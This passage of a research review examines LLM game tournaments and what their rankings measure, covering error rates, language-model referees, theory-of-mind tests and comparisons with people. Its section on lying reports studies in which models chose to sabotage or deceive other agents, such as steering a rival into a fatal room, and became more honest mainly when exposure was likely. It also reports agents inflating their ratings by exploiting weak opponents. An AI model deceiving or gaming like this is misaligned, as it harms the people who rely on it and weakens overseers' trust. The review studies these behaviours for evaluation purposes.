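It is harder to tell how much other players' errors contributed to RLGaming's first place. The entry won 95 of its 130 games. If it won all 61 games in which another player made a fatal error and lost the four in which it made one itself, it won only 34 of the remaining 65, or 52%. But some of the other players' errors probably came from its teammates and hurt it, in which case it won more than 52% of the games without fatal errors. Win rates for those games would show how much the errors helped it.

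The Efficient division's small pool of entries made the problem worse. With only seven Secret Mafia entries for six seats, nearly every game included the entry from a team called Order of the Phoenix. That entry made errors in 111 of its 132 games. The published counts imply that nearly all of the Efficient division's games contained an error, compared with about 42% of the Unlimited division's.

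In Codenames, the label "opponent" is misleading. The five Efficient entries made 43 fatal errors, and their counts of other players' fatal errors add up to 129. That is exactly three times as many, so the organisers must have counted each error once for each of the other three players at the table, including the partner of the player who made it. If partners were random, about a third of In2AI's 34 "opponent" errors were made by its own partner and lost it the game.

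Errors appear to have affected the Colonel Blotto results less, but only near the top of the rankings. Corleone, the fourth-placed Efficient entry, won 73 of its 183 games, and 71 of those wins were forfeits. It won two of the other 112 games. All 71 forfeits came from Odyssean's entry, which forfeited 77 of its 79 games and made about three fifths of all errors in the game's final stage across both divisions.

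As a rule of thumb, the organisers suggest that a ranking mainly measures how well players cope with others' failures if more than about 30% of games contain an error and the typical broken game ends before half its normal length. They drew these limits from the same four games, so the rule still needs testing elsewhere. It also applies to each type of game as a whole, so it would not flag Colonel Blotto despite Corleone's forfeits.

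### The Prisoner's Dilemma beside Secret Mafia

Concordia and the Mafia tournaments differ in their models, scaffolds, referees and ratings as well as their games. Nobody can tell from them whether teams that do well in mixed-motive games also do well in hidden-role games. MindGames ran both kinds on one platform, with the same interface and rating method, and three teams had Efficient entries in both:

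| Team | Prisoner's Dilemma | Games won | Secret Mafia | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corleone | 2nd of 5 | 47.5% | 6th of 7 | 32.9% |
| RLGaming | 4th of 5 | 1.9% | 1st of 7 | 73.1% |
| Odyssean | 5th of 5 | 7.2% | 3rd of 7 | 46.2% |

Success in one game didn't guarantee success in the other. However, this comparison covers only three teams, and they entered different agents in the two tracks. RLGaming, for instance, used a Llama model for the Prisoner's Dilemma and a Qwen model for Secret Mafia.

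The scoring also changed what the Prisoner's Dilemma measured. In each pairing, mutual cooperation earns both players 3 points and mutual defection earns both 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The player or players with the highest final total win, and everyone else loses. All three players therefore win if they always cooperate and tie on 30 points, but they also all win if they always defect and tie on 10. Mutual cooperation is then worth no more than mutual defection, so the game no longer meets the definition of a social dilemma.

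Players do better by forming an alliance. Two players who cooperate with each other and defect against the third earn at least 4 points a round, while a third player who defects earns 2. In this respect, the game is closer to So Long Sucker than to Concordia, which tried to reward mutual gains. RLGaming prompted its Unlimited entry, which ran on GPT-5, to build trust by cooperating early and then defect.

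The game's record of zero errors isn't reassuring either. An agent that wrote nonsense in every decision phase would cooperate by default, and the other two could take 5 points from it each round. Its errors would still give away wins without appearing in the error table. *MINDGAMES* acknowledges that the zero is partly an artefact, yet treats this ranking as one of the two most interpretable. The organisers released the agents' raw replies, so anyone could check how many of the "cooperate" moves were substituted for invalid replies.

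No way of handling invalid actions is neutral. *Helmsman of the Masses?* (2024), a study of Werewolf, replaced unreadable night actions with random ones, and treated unreadable speeches as silence and unreadable votes as abstentions. These rules keep the game going, but a villager who abstains by accident still weakens the town.

### What the best entries had in common

Most of the leading agents did more than pass text between the game and a model. Five of the six entries that finished in the top three of a Secret Mafia division forced the model's output into a fixed format. The sixth, from Odyssean, did not, but it still made no errors in 106 games. Several entries also kept an explicit record of who was alive and what each player had claimed.

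In2AI, the team behind MegaMind in the Concordia contest, came first in both Generalization divisions. Here the team could train the model as well as build a scaffold, which was all Concordia allowed. During training, a validator ended any game in which the agent broke a rule and recorded the error, so the agent could learn from the penalty. The resulting eight-billion-parameter model finished ahead of entries using GPT-5.

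STARS, second in the Efficient division, had its model write and run Python code to check moves before making them. The code was supposed to catch illegal Codenames clues, but STARS still gave them in 17 of 69 games, compared with 4 of 69 for In2AI.

Adding a memory sometimes made agents play worse. In RLGaming's own tests of its Secret Mafia agent, better prompts raised the win rate from 21.7% to 25.0%, but adding a memory that tracked each player's likely role lowered it to 16.7%. The same design reached 45.0% only after the team had trained the model on games played by a stronger one. Another team, Tungsten, also found that its agent played worse with a memory than without one. Memory may hurt a small model because the model writes poor notes and then acts on them.

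Tungsten also had to stop its mafia agents from revealing their role in public, a mistake Mythomax made on Guzus's site. It let the model reason privately and had a program pass on only the part of its output meant for the other players.

*LLM CHESS* (2025) shows that errors that cut games short can hide much of a player's skill. DeepSeek R1 playing alone finished only 62.4% of its games normally and scored 32.3% against an opponent that moved at random. When GPT-4.1 mini also proposed moves and GPT-4.1 combined the proposals, every game finished normally and the score rose to 62.9%. The extra models may also have found better moves, so finishing more games may not explain the whole gain.

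### Opponents that rarely break the rules

The organisers' remedy is a frozen reference set, MG-Ref, with three entries for the Generalization games and four for Secret Mafia. A new agent plays 198 games against these entries, including 96 games of Secret Mafia. Only the new agent's rating changes, and the report on its results lists both sides' errors next to the rating.

This should help a lot in Secret Mafia. The four reference agents made fatal errors in 0% to 9% of their games. At those rates, one of them will make a fatal error in about one game in five, whereas about half of the Efficient games in the competition contained a fatal error. Codenames will improve less, because STARS is one of the reference agents. At the rates seen in the competition, about 35% of games would still end with a reference agent's illegal clue, which is above the organisers' 30% limit.

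On the competition's open ladder, some agents inflated their ratings by repeatedly beating weak baseline agents that were always online. MG-Ref removes one way of doing this by holding its reference agents' ratings fixed, but an agent could still learn to exploit those opponents. RLGaming found that its Colonel Blotto agent had learned to counter particular opponents' troop allocations rather than to play well in general. MG-Ref also reuses the same random seeds, so an agent could adapt to particular deals of the roles.

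Secret opponents, like Concordia's held-out background players, would be harder to exploit. But much of MG-Ref's appeal is that developers can run the test on their own machines, which they couldn't do if the opponents were secret.

### Error rates of newer models

The Efficient entries were small models from 2025, and the best models of 2026 make far fewer errors. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested models on xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and recorded how often they lost by naming an invalid move or giving none. Each figure comes from 357 trials:

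| Model | Sighted | Restricted observation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 25.5% | 3.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1.1% | 93.8% |

Forfeits would cause few problems in a tournament among the top three models in this table. If Mistral Large 3 were included, forfeits might ruin the tournament or hardly affect it, depending on how much of the position the players could see. The error-prone models were not always weak, since Qwen won more sighted trials than most.

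Errors can also cluster around one awkward rule. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test based on the board game Ludo, Qwen-Plus made illegal moves 4% of the time overall, but 43% of the time when the dice would have moved a piece past the final square.

Organisers can remove most illegal moves by letting the model choose from a list. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) did this for a card game with hidden cards. Gemma 4 31B named an illegal move 21 times in 135,319 decisions, and Qwen3 30B never did. But Qwen won exactly 50% of its games against a player that chose at random, so an agent can follow the rules perfectly and still play no better than random. Lists work less well if the model can't produce the required format. Secret Mafia's night prompt also listed the valid targets, but most of the game's errors were still unreadable replies.

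Allowing one retry may help less than it seems to if one failure makes another more likely. If a player's votes fail 5% of the time and failures are independent, a vote and its retry will both fail 0.25% of the time. If the first failure raises the chance of a second to 50%, both will fail 2.5% of the time. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) gives a reason to expect repeated failures. In earlier tests on tool use and program repair, a record of a failed action made small models more likely to repeat it, mostly because the text of the action was now in their context.

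### When the referee is a language model

In MindGames the referee is an ordinary program, so an invalid action leaves a clear record. Concordia's game master and scorer rely on language models, so an agent's nonsense may become a plausible event that nobody notices. The game master can also make wrong rulings. Smith and colleagues don't report how often this happened in the contest, but tests of model referees elsewhere suggest how large the problem could be.

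*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as referees of single actions in a horror role-playing game. The models had to decide whether an action was risky enough to need a dice roll, and experienced human referees had agreed on the right answers. On average, the models skipped 9.26% of the required rolls. They almost never demanded an unnecessary roll (0.08%).

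The models misjudged 3.63% of plainly worded actions, but 17.05% of actions that came with an irrelevant argument, such as the claim that a wall's rough bricks make it easy to climb. GPT-5.4 misjudged 43% of the actions that came with such an argument.

This could affect the Concordia contest's main finding about individual agents, that persuasion set the best agents apart from the baseline. An agent that argues well might persuade the game master instead of the other players. For example, an elder in State Formation could write that the villagers, having seen the raiders' fires, naturally agree to the alliance, and the game master might record that they agree. Nobody has shown that this happened, but no one could tell it apart from real persuasion by the score alone.

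Referees can also be inconsistent. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had models rule twice on the same 378 actions from a crisis exercise, using the same die rolls. When the referee set the difficulty of each action freely, the second run changed 15.9% of outcomes for Claude Opus 5 and 13.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the referee started from a number in the rulebook and could adjust it, those figures fell to 2.9% and 6.1%. If a game depends on five rulings and each has a 15% chance of changing, a second run will match all five only 44% of the time. If each has a 3% chance, it will match all five 86% of the time.

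The total number of successful actions hides this. Letting Opus 5 rule freely, rather than applying the rulebook alone, changed 47 outcomes but raised the total by only 9, because most of the changes cancelled out. An organiser who checked only whether the referee was too generous would have found little wrong. Epstein's figures measure only consistency, so they would not reveal a mistake that a referee makes every time.

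One consistent mistake is to enforce a rule that doesn't exist. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) describes a farming game whose written rules lacked two restrictions that common sense would suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro applied them anyway when predicting what would happen in the game. A game master in Concordia could easily do the same, because Concordia's stories resemble real strikes and markets.

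Better models seem more likely to stop making illegal moves than to solve this problem. In Chen and colleagues' test, the overall error rate of OpenAI's models rose from 14.3% for GPT-5 to 18.2% for GPT-5.4, then fell to 7.2% for GPT-5.5. The older DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest rate, 2.5%. Players may also become more persuasive. Referees misjudged 17.0% of the actions written by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 2.1% of those by GPT-5.4, although the two models also invented different situations, some of them harder to judge.

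Even the strongest models still struggle to track consequences. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on predicting how a simulated environment would respond to an action, and compared their answers with what the real program did. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 49.6% correct. When a change had to carry over to other objects that depended on it, the models averaged 5.1%. This is a stricter test than refereeing a conversation, but a referee has to track the same kind of consequences when a strike alters wages, savings and the next day's vote.

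Organisers can avoid much of this by using ordinary code for the bookkeeping, as Concordia already does with its characters' money. For rulings that need judgment, they could rerun the referee on the recorded actions and publish how many outcomes change.

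## What play shows that fixed questions do not

Tournament matches cost more to run than static benchmarks and are harder to repeat. They also give noisy results and often end in formatting errors. They are worth running only if they measure something that fixed questions do not.

The case for tournaments rests on four premises: that how good a move is depends on who responds to it, that knowing what others believe is different from using that knowledge, that a test with improving opponents remains useful, and that a result in a game is evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. Each premise has supporting evidence and faces a serious objection, and all four would matter less if tournament ratings only repeated the results of ordinary ability tests.

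### A good move depends on who answers it

In Avalon, the good players try to complete quests by choosing parties with no evil members, who can secretly make a quest fail. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, had teams of four identical good agents play teams of two identical evil agents, with 20 games per pairing. The good teams included OpenAI's o4-mini, a scaffold called ReCon that takes GPT-4.1 through set reasoning steps, and their own agent, GRAIL. These are the good teams' win rates:

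| Good team | Against evil o4-mini | Against evil DeepSeek-R1 | Against evil ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| ReCon | 25% | 50% | 15% |
| GRAIL | 90% | 70% | 45% |

A good team of o4-mini won twice as often as ReCon against an evil o4-mini team and half as often against an evil DeepSeek-R1 team. With 20 games per pairing, either difference alone could be luck, but a reversal this large would be unusual if the opponent didn't matter. In a tournament with equal numbers of the two evil teams, both good teams would win 37.5% of their games. If three quarters of the evil teams were o4-mini, the good o4-mini team would win 44% and ReCon 31%.

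The right move in Avalon depends on who the other players are, so an answer key would have to specify them. The same dependence may explain why MegaMind fell from first place to last when it met other entries in the Concordia contest.

The objection is that a fixed panel of opponents supplies an answer key, at least in principle. Once the organisers freeze the opponents' strategies, the opponents become part of the environment. In every situation the agent might reach, some action has the highest expected return against them, much as an exam question has a right answer. MG-Ref, with its frozen opponents and reused random seeds, is a static test in this sense, and so were Concordia's held-out scenarios.

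Even so, a frozen panel can test how an agent deals with the consequences of its own moves, which a list of questions about prewritten conversations can't. An agent that insults its partner in the first round has to bargain with an offended partner in the second. The organisers also don't need to know the best move to score the agent, so they don't need an answer key, which could contain mistakes.

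The objection does show that testing how an agent responds to others doesn't require an open tournament. A fixed panel of agents is enough if the organisers choose it well. Open tournaments are useful for finding out how agents cope with opponents that nobody selected in advance, but their rankings can change whenever the entries change.

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) ran a fixed set of ten models through 22 games in a role-balanced schedule. The gap between two models could depend heavily on which side they played. In Resistance, the game on which Avalon is based, hidden spies try to sabotage the majority's missions. GPT-5-mini and the small model Qwen2.5-3B had nearly the same rating as spies (1076 and 1050), but were 693 points apart when they played in the majority (1296 and 603). The paper attributes GPT-5-mini's strength in the majority to keeping spies off the teams it proposed.

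### Knowing what others believe and using it

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look. Researchers ask language models similar questions in writing.

*Observer, Not Player* (2025) follows earlier work in distinguishing literal theory of mind (predicting others) from functional theory of mind (adapting to them). A model that says Sally will look in the basket shows the first kind. To show the second, it would have to act on that prediction, for instance by telling Sally the marble is in the box when it wants her to find it.

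Games can reveal a large gap between what a model can say and what it does. In Chameleon, one of the *SocialGym* games, everyone except one player knows a secret word. The players give clues to show that they know it, while the odd one out tries to blend in. If asked, a model could probably say that one player doesn't know the word. But half of the ten models gave away their side's secret in Chameleon and in a similar game, Spyfall. The stronger models kept the word out of their clues but then often named it in the discussion. In Mini-Mafia, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it was inclined to believe the detective and then voted to arrest her.

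*Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) tested theory of mind with a two-player game in which a player may or may not know who its partner is. Only frontier models succeeded at the game. Weaker models failed when one or both players didn't know who their partner was, often because they confused their own knowledge with their partner's. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that improving models' scores on static tests didn't always improve their live interaction with people.

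However, well-designed questions can expose the same gap without any play. *DialToM* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions based on real human conversations. Models were very good at inferring a speaker's state of mind, but struggled to predict where the conversation would go when given only a description of that state of mind. Other fixed tests have moved closer to real situations. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes one that leaves out giveaway words such as "thinks", one with questions about what Alice thinks Bob thinks, and one in which beliefs change over time.

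A single question can sometimes be more informative than a tournament, because it can show why a model loses and not only that it loses. Rahimirad and colleagues describe a game of Avalon with five players, two of them evil. A quest by Alice and Bob fails, and so does one by Carol and Dave. Each pair must include one of the two evil players, so Eve must be good. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters missed this, and the sample answer in the paper gives every player a 50% chance of being evil.

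Play can also help locate a weakness if researchers vary one part of the agent at a time. GRAIL uses a language model for conversation and a separate program, a factor graph, to infer the players' roles from parties, votes and quest results. When Rahimirad and colleagues let the graph do all the inference, the agent still won 75% of its games with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. When they relied on the language model's judgment of the players instead, the agent did much worse with the smaller models. The smaller models' main problem was therefore working out who was evil, rather than talking about it.

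The premise is true, then, but it supports tournaments less strongly than it first appears to, because fixed questions can also show that a model has trouble using what it knows about other minds. Games are better for finding out how often a model forgets what other players know, because a fixed question tells the model which belief matters. In Chameleon, a player has to remember unprompted, several messages into a discussion, that somebody at the table doesn't know the word.

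### Opponents that keep improving

Static benchmarks become less useful when they are saturated, meaning the best models answer nearly everything correctly, or contaminated, meaning the questions and answers have ended up in training data. Murphy designed Agent Island to avoid both problems.

The game is based on the television show *Survivor*, and its seven players have anonymous names. In each of the five elimination rounds, every player chooses another for a private conversation and argues publicly to stay in the game before the secret vote. The five eliminated players choose between the two finalists, so a player who betrays others to survive will later need their votes.

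Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. GPT-5.5 came first, winning 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with the 14% expected if all seven players in a game were equally strong. Its estimated strength was 5.64, and GPT-5.2, in second place, had 3.10. Under the rating model, this gives GPT-5.5 a 64% chance of finishing ahead of GPT-5.2.

A stronger model could do better than 45%, and could beat the leader even if the leader won nearly every game, so in this sense the test has no maximum score. But Murphy notes that it could still saturate if models stopped improving at the game, because the leaders would then take turns beating each other.

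Games that have a safe strategy can reach this point sooner. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate new two-player card games with betting and hidden cards, and had twelve models play more than 40,000 matches. It also calculated an equilibrium for 27 games. Frontier models already broke even against equilibrium play, while weaker models lost to it.

GPT-6 Astra had the largest advantage, 0.72 chips per game, but GPT-5.4, about six months older, had 0.64, and the margins of error overlap. In Patel's games of Blood on the Clocktower, which depend on talk and teamwork, the same two models performed very differently. Shadarevian and colleagues can generate harder games as models improve. In the eight hardest of their 50 games, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as large, but the results still did not distinguish the top six.

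Contamination is also harder to avoid than it seems. Agent Island has no answers to memorise, but models can learn strategies in advance. Olson and colleagues point out that guides to well-known games such as Avalon and Diplomacy are easy to find online, and developers can also train a model on the games themselves. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, did this with Qwen3-4B and tested it against the much stronger Gemma 3 27B:

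| Games | Win rate before training | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Three games used in training | 33% | 81% |
| Three other games | 39% | 54% |

The 15-point gain on unfamiliar games suggests that the model learned something general. But it gained 48 points on the games it had practised, so most of that improvement was probably specific to them. A high rating in a popular game may therefore partly reflect practice. The best protection against this is to use newly generated games, like those in *GENSTRAT*, which a model can't have seen before.

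The main objection to this premise is that relative ratings have no fixed scale. If all the models on Agent Island became more persuasive by the same amount, their ratings would stay the same, but their scores on a static persuasion test would rise.

The ratings also depend on who votes. Voters favoured finalists from their own provider by an average of 8.3 percentage points. This bias was largest for OpenAI finalists, at 15.7 points, and not statistically detectable for Anthropic finalists, at 3.7 points. The names were anonymous, so the voters may have recognised a familiar style or preferred arguments similar to their own.

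This can decide close games. Suppose each of five voters would otherwise be equally likely to choose either finalist, but one finalist and two of the voters are OpenAI models. If those two voters are each 15.7 percentage points more likely to vote for the OpenAI finalist, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 62%. The top four models on Agent Island are all from OpenAI, so part of their lead may come from one another's votes.

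Organisers can add fixed reference points to the scale. MG-Ref uses frozen opponents and *GENSTRAT* uses equilibrium play, though a game of free conversation is far too large to solve for an equilibrium. Organisers can also compare models with people.

### Comparisons with people

Two studies of hidden-role games include human players. They disagree about whether people or models are better at deceiving.

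*Hidden in Plain Text* compares 35 games of Mafia played by GPT-4o with 28 games played by people recruited online. Another model, GPT-4 Turbo, read the transcripts without seeing the players' roles and named two suspects. It correctly named at least one mafia member in 52.3% of its attempts on the GPT-4o transcripts and 58.6% on the human ones. The paper concludes that language models blend in better and deceive more effectively than people.

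The evidence for this is weak. The human games were slightly smaller on average, so random guesses would catch someone 40.3% of the time, compared with 37.8% in the model games. The detector beat chance by 18.3 points in the human games and 14.5 in the model games, so adjusting for chance reduces the difference from 6.4 points to 3.8. The percentages also count each game up to four times, because the detector made a new guess for each day of play. Even if all those guesses were independent, the 6.4-point difference would be smaller than its standard error of about 7. On the fourth day, the detector did better in the model games (78%) than in the human ones (62.5%), although few games lasted that long.

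The GPT-4o transcripts were also much longer, averaging 269 messages of 110 words each, or about 29,500 words. The human games averaged 73 messages of six words each, or about 430 words. The detector may have missed a mafia member in the GPT-4o games simply because the transcripts were so long.

Rahimirad and colleagues ran games of Avalon with three copies of an agent and one human on the good team and two humans on the evil team. The participants did not know that any of the players were AI agents. Good teams with GRAIL won 10 of 15 games (67%), and those with o4-mini won 4 of 15 (27%).

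Rahimirad and colleagues call GRAIL the first language agent to defeat human players in a controlled study. But 10 wins in 15 games are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 42% to 85%, and the difference from o4-mini narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). The human opponents were novices. More importantly, the study included no games in which the good side was all human. If all-human good sides also won about two thirds of their games, GRAIL would be no better than the people it replaced.

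The players' votes are better evidence. GRAIL was significantly better than the human players at approving parties with no evil members and rejecting the others. This suggests that GRAIL can detect evil players better than a novice can. The votes don't measure how well GRAIL lies, because it can only play on the good side.

GRAIL was less certain who was evil when the evil players were human than when they were models. Rahimirad and colleagues take this to mean that people are better at deception, the opposite of the conclusion in *Hidden in Plain Text*. But erratic choices also make a player hard to read, even one who is not a good liar, and the results for evil agents depend on how the experimenters prompted them.

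All the models in both studies date from 2024 or 2025, so neither study shows how the best models of 2026 compare with people. A better experiment would have people and current models play the same roles in the same games, with the same limit on message length, and include some all-human games.

### Skill at lying and willingness to lie

A model's win rate as a werewolf, like its deception score in Mini-Mafia, measures its skill at lying, not its willingness to lie, though some organisers, including Google DeepMind, hope that hidden-role games will also help show how safe models are outside them.

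*LieCraft*, by Olson and colleagues, lets the players choose. At the start of each mission, five players secretly decide whether to cooperate or to sabotage the mission. Saboteurs know everyone's role and can earn a large bonus if they escape detection, while cooperators earn points for exposing them. The same rules come with ten different stories, such as a fantasy quest, a hospital that allocates care, and an insurer that handles claims. Olson and colleagues ran more than 1,000 games with twelve models and recorded how often each model chose to cooperate:

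| Model | All ten stories | Fantasy quest | Financial crisis | Insurance | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 76% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 71% | 90% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 | 78% | 12% | 83% | 95% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 85% | 15% | 100% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 13% | 13% | 23% | 29% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose sabotage least often but was the most successful at it. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it most often and was less successful. Claude would rank first for both honesty and success at deception, so judging how much to trust a model requires measuring both.

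The separation is not complete, however, because the experiment can measure a model's skill only in missions where it chose to sabotage. If Claude played each story equally often, more than nine tenths of its sabotage came from two of them: the fantasy quest and a story about a criminal gang, which reverses the ethics by making the police the other side. Claude's success in these two stories may not show how well it would deceive people in the hospital story, where it always cooperated.

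Willingness to sabotage also varied greatly with the story, so a single figure for a model's honesty would hide important differences. Gemma 3 27B never sabotaged the insurer but chose sabotage in 85% of its missions in the financial crisis, although the rules were the same. Olson and colleagues designed the realistic stories partly because models may treat an obvious game as exempt from ordinary ethics. Qwen2.5 fits this idea, since it chose sabotage in 88% of fantasy missions and far less often elsewhere, but Gemma was more honest in the fantasy quest than in most of the realistic stories.

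The rules of *LieCraft* still include sabotage as one of two official roles. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) gives no agent a deceptive role. Four agents have to spread themselves across four rooms, three of which contain food, while the fourth is a "death room". One agent knows which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. An agent alone in a food room scores 2, two agents sharing a food room score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent in the death room loses 1.

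If everyone avoids the death room, the best possible total is 6, with two agents sharing a room. If one agent enters it and the others each find a food room of their own, the total is 5, but each of those three agents scores 2. The informed agent can therefore avoid sharing by letting another agent enter the death room, which lowers the group's total by 1 point and the victim's score by at least 2. This makes it a mixed-motive game in which an agent can gain by lying.

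Eight frontier models each played the informed agent 49 times and behaved deceptively in 73% of the runs. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs. Grok more often stayed silent or agreed to a plan that would send someone there (69%). Casey and colleagues count such silence and agreement as deception too, so Grok's rate would be much lower under a definition that required a false statement. Within the same family, more capable models were not more honest.

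Two changes to the prompts help explain the behavior. When Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them knew the location of the death room, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. When they told the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal, only one model changed. The models seem to have responded more to the risk of exposure than to the harm. It is also possible that the other agents may start asking who has the information, so the informed agent would have to lie outright rather than just stay silent. In either case, anyone who had seen only the games in which all the agents were told that one of them knew the location would have thought most of these models far more honest.

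The scores alone would not have revealed the deception. An honest agent that warns the others and arranges to have a food room to itself scores 2, the same as one that lures a competitor into the death room. To tell them apart, Casey and colleagues had a panel of three language models label the messages, then combined the labels with the agents' choices. Human annotators agreed with the resulting category 85% of the time on a sample of 24 runs.

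The Concordia contest raises the same doubt about cooperation. In a scenario designed to reward cooperation, a selfish agent that calculates well cooperates as reliably as one that cares about fairness. The score shows whether the agent can find a good deal, but not whether it would keep the deal if it could profit by secretly breaking it.

The contest can test an agent's ability to cooperate even when cooperation is in the agent's own interest, since many useful agreements are between people looking after their own interests. But the results then reveal less about the agent's character. To learn more, the organisers could run each scenario twice, once with cooperation as the best choice and once with a small, hidden reward for cheating. An agent that cooperated in the first version and cheated in the second would be able to cooperate but unwilling to do so when cheating was rewarded.

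### Whether the ratings repeat general ability

If the same models came first in every kind of test, tournaments would be a laborious way to measure general ability. He et al. checked whether they do by comparing the ratings in *SocialGym* with scores on static benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro and GPQA) and theory of mind (ToMBench and FANToM). A correlation of 1 means two tests rank the models in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

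| Type of game | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | ToMBench | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role games, such as Werewolf | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Simple matrix games, such as Chicken | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Economic games, such as bargaining | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.41 |

ToMBench scores alone could have predicted the hidden-role ranking quite well, which weakens the case for testing models with Mafia-type games. Static theory-of-mind scores also predicted which models would keep a secret. The correlation with FANToM was 0.85 in Chameleon and 0.91 in Spyfall, while the correlations with MMLU-Pro and GPQA were only 0.34 to 0.51.

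But the ten models ranged widely in ability, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5-mini, and a wide range makes correlations higher. Age, for example, predicts reading ability very well across a primary school but hardly at all within one class. Static tests might predict who wins at Werewolf much less well among the best models of 2026, which are much closer in general ability.

The economic games, the most similar to Concordia's bargaining, appear to measure something different. If so, this is the best argument in the table for running tournaments. But with only ten models, a measured correlation of −0.05 is compatible with a true one as high as about 0.6. The scoring may also have lowered the correlation, because in most of these games the agent with the higher payoff counts as the winner.

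Suppose two agents are dividing 100 tokens and will get nothing if they don't agree. An agent that accepts 40 is better off than with no deal, but the tournament records a 40–60 loss. If it refuses, the tournament records a tie. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half. He et al. treat this as a weakness, which it is under their scoring, but an agent that cared about its own payoff would often be right to accept. The scoring turns a mixed-motive game into a competition, so the rating partly measures whether a model identifies beating its partner as the goal.

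Models also rank differently in different types of game, so a single rating for social skill would be misleading. Ratings in hidden-role games correlated at 0.88 with those in two games of open alliances and elimination, but bluffing, matrix and economic games produced different rankings. Gemma 3 4B came third in the bluffing games, while the much larger Gemma 3 27B came last. Qwen3-1.7B had the lowest overall rating but came first in three individual games. Most games had only 54 rounds per model, so some of these surprises are probably luck, but the differences between families of games were larger than chance would explain.

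The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that neither larger models nor standard reasoning methods reliably improve social strategic behavior. This seems to conflict with Agent Island and *GENSTRAT*, where newer and larger models generally did better. The results may differ because those two tournaments reward players for beating others, while the survey's main finding is that models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly. General progress may help models more in contests than in situations where two sides must agree on a plan.

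The best evidence that games measure a separate ability comes from *GENSTRAT*. Its ranking predicted how well the models would do in games not used to produce it, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The ranking predicted this better than a leaderboard of general ability did, and it still had predictive value after Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for general ability. But they built all of these games with the same software, and the ranking comes from card games without free conversation. A similar test for Mafia or Concordia would need a few dozen models of roughly equal general ability, to check whether success in one conversational game still predicts success in another.
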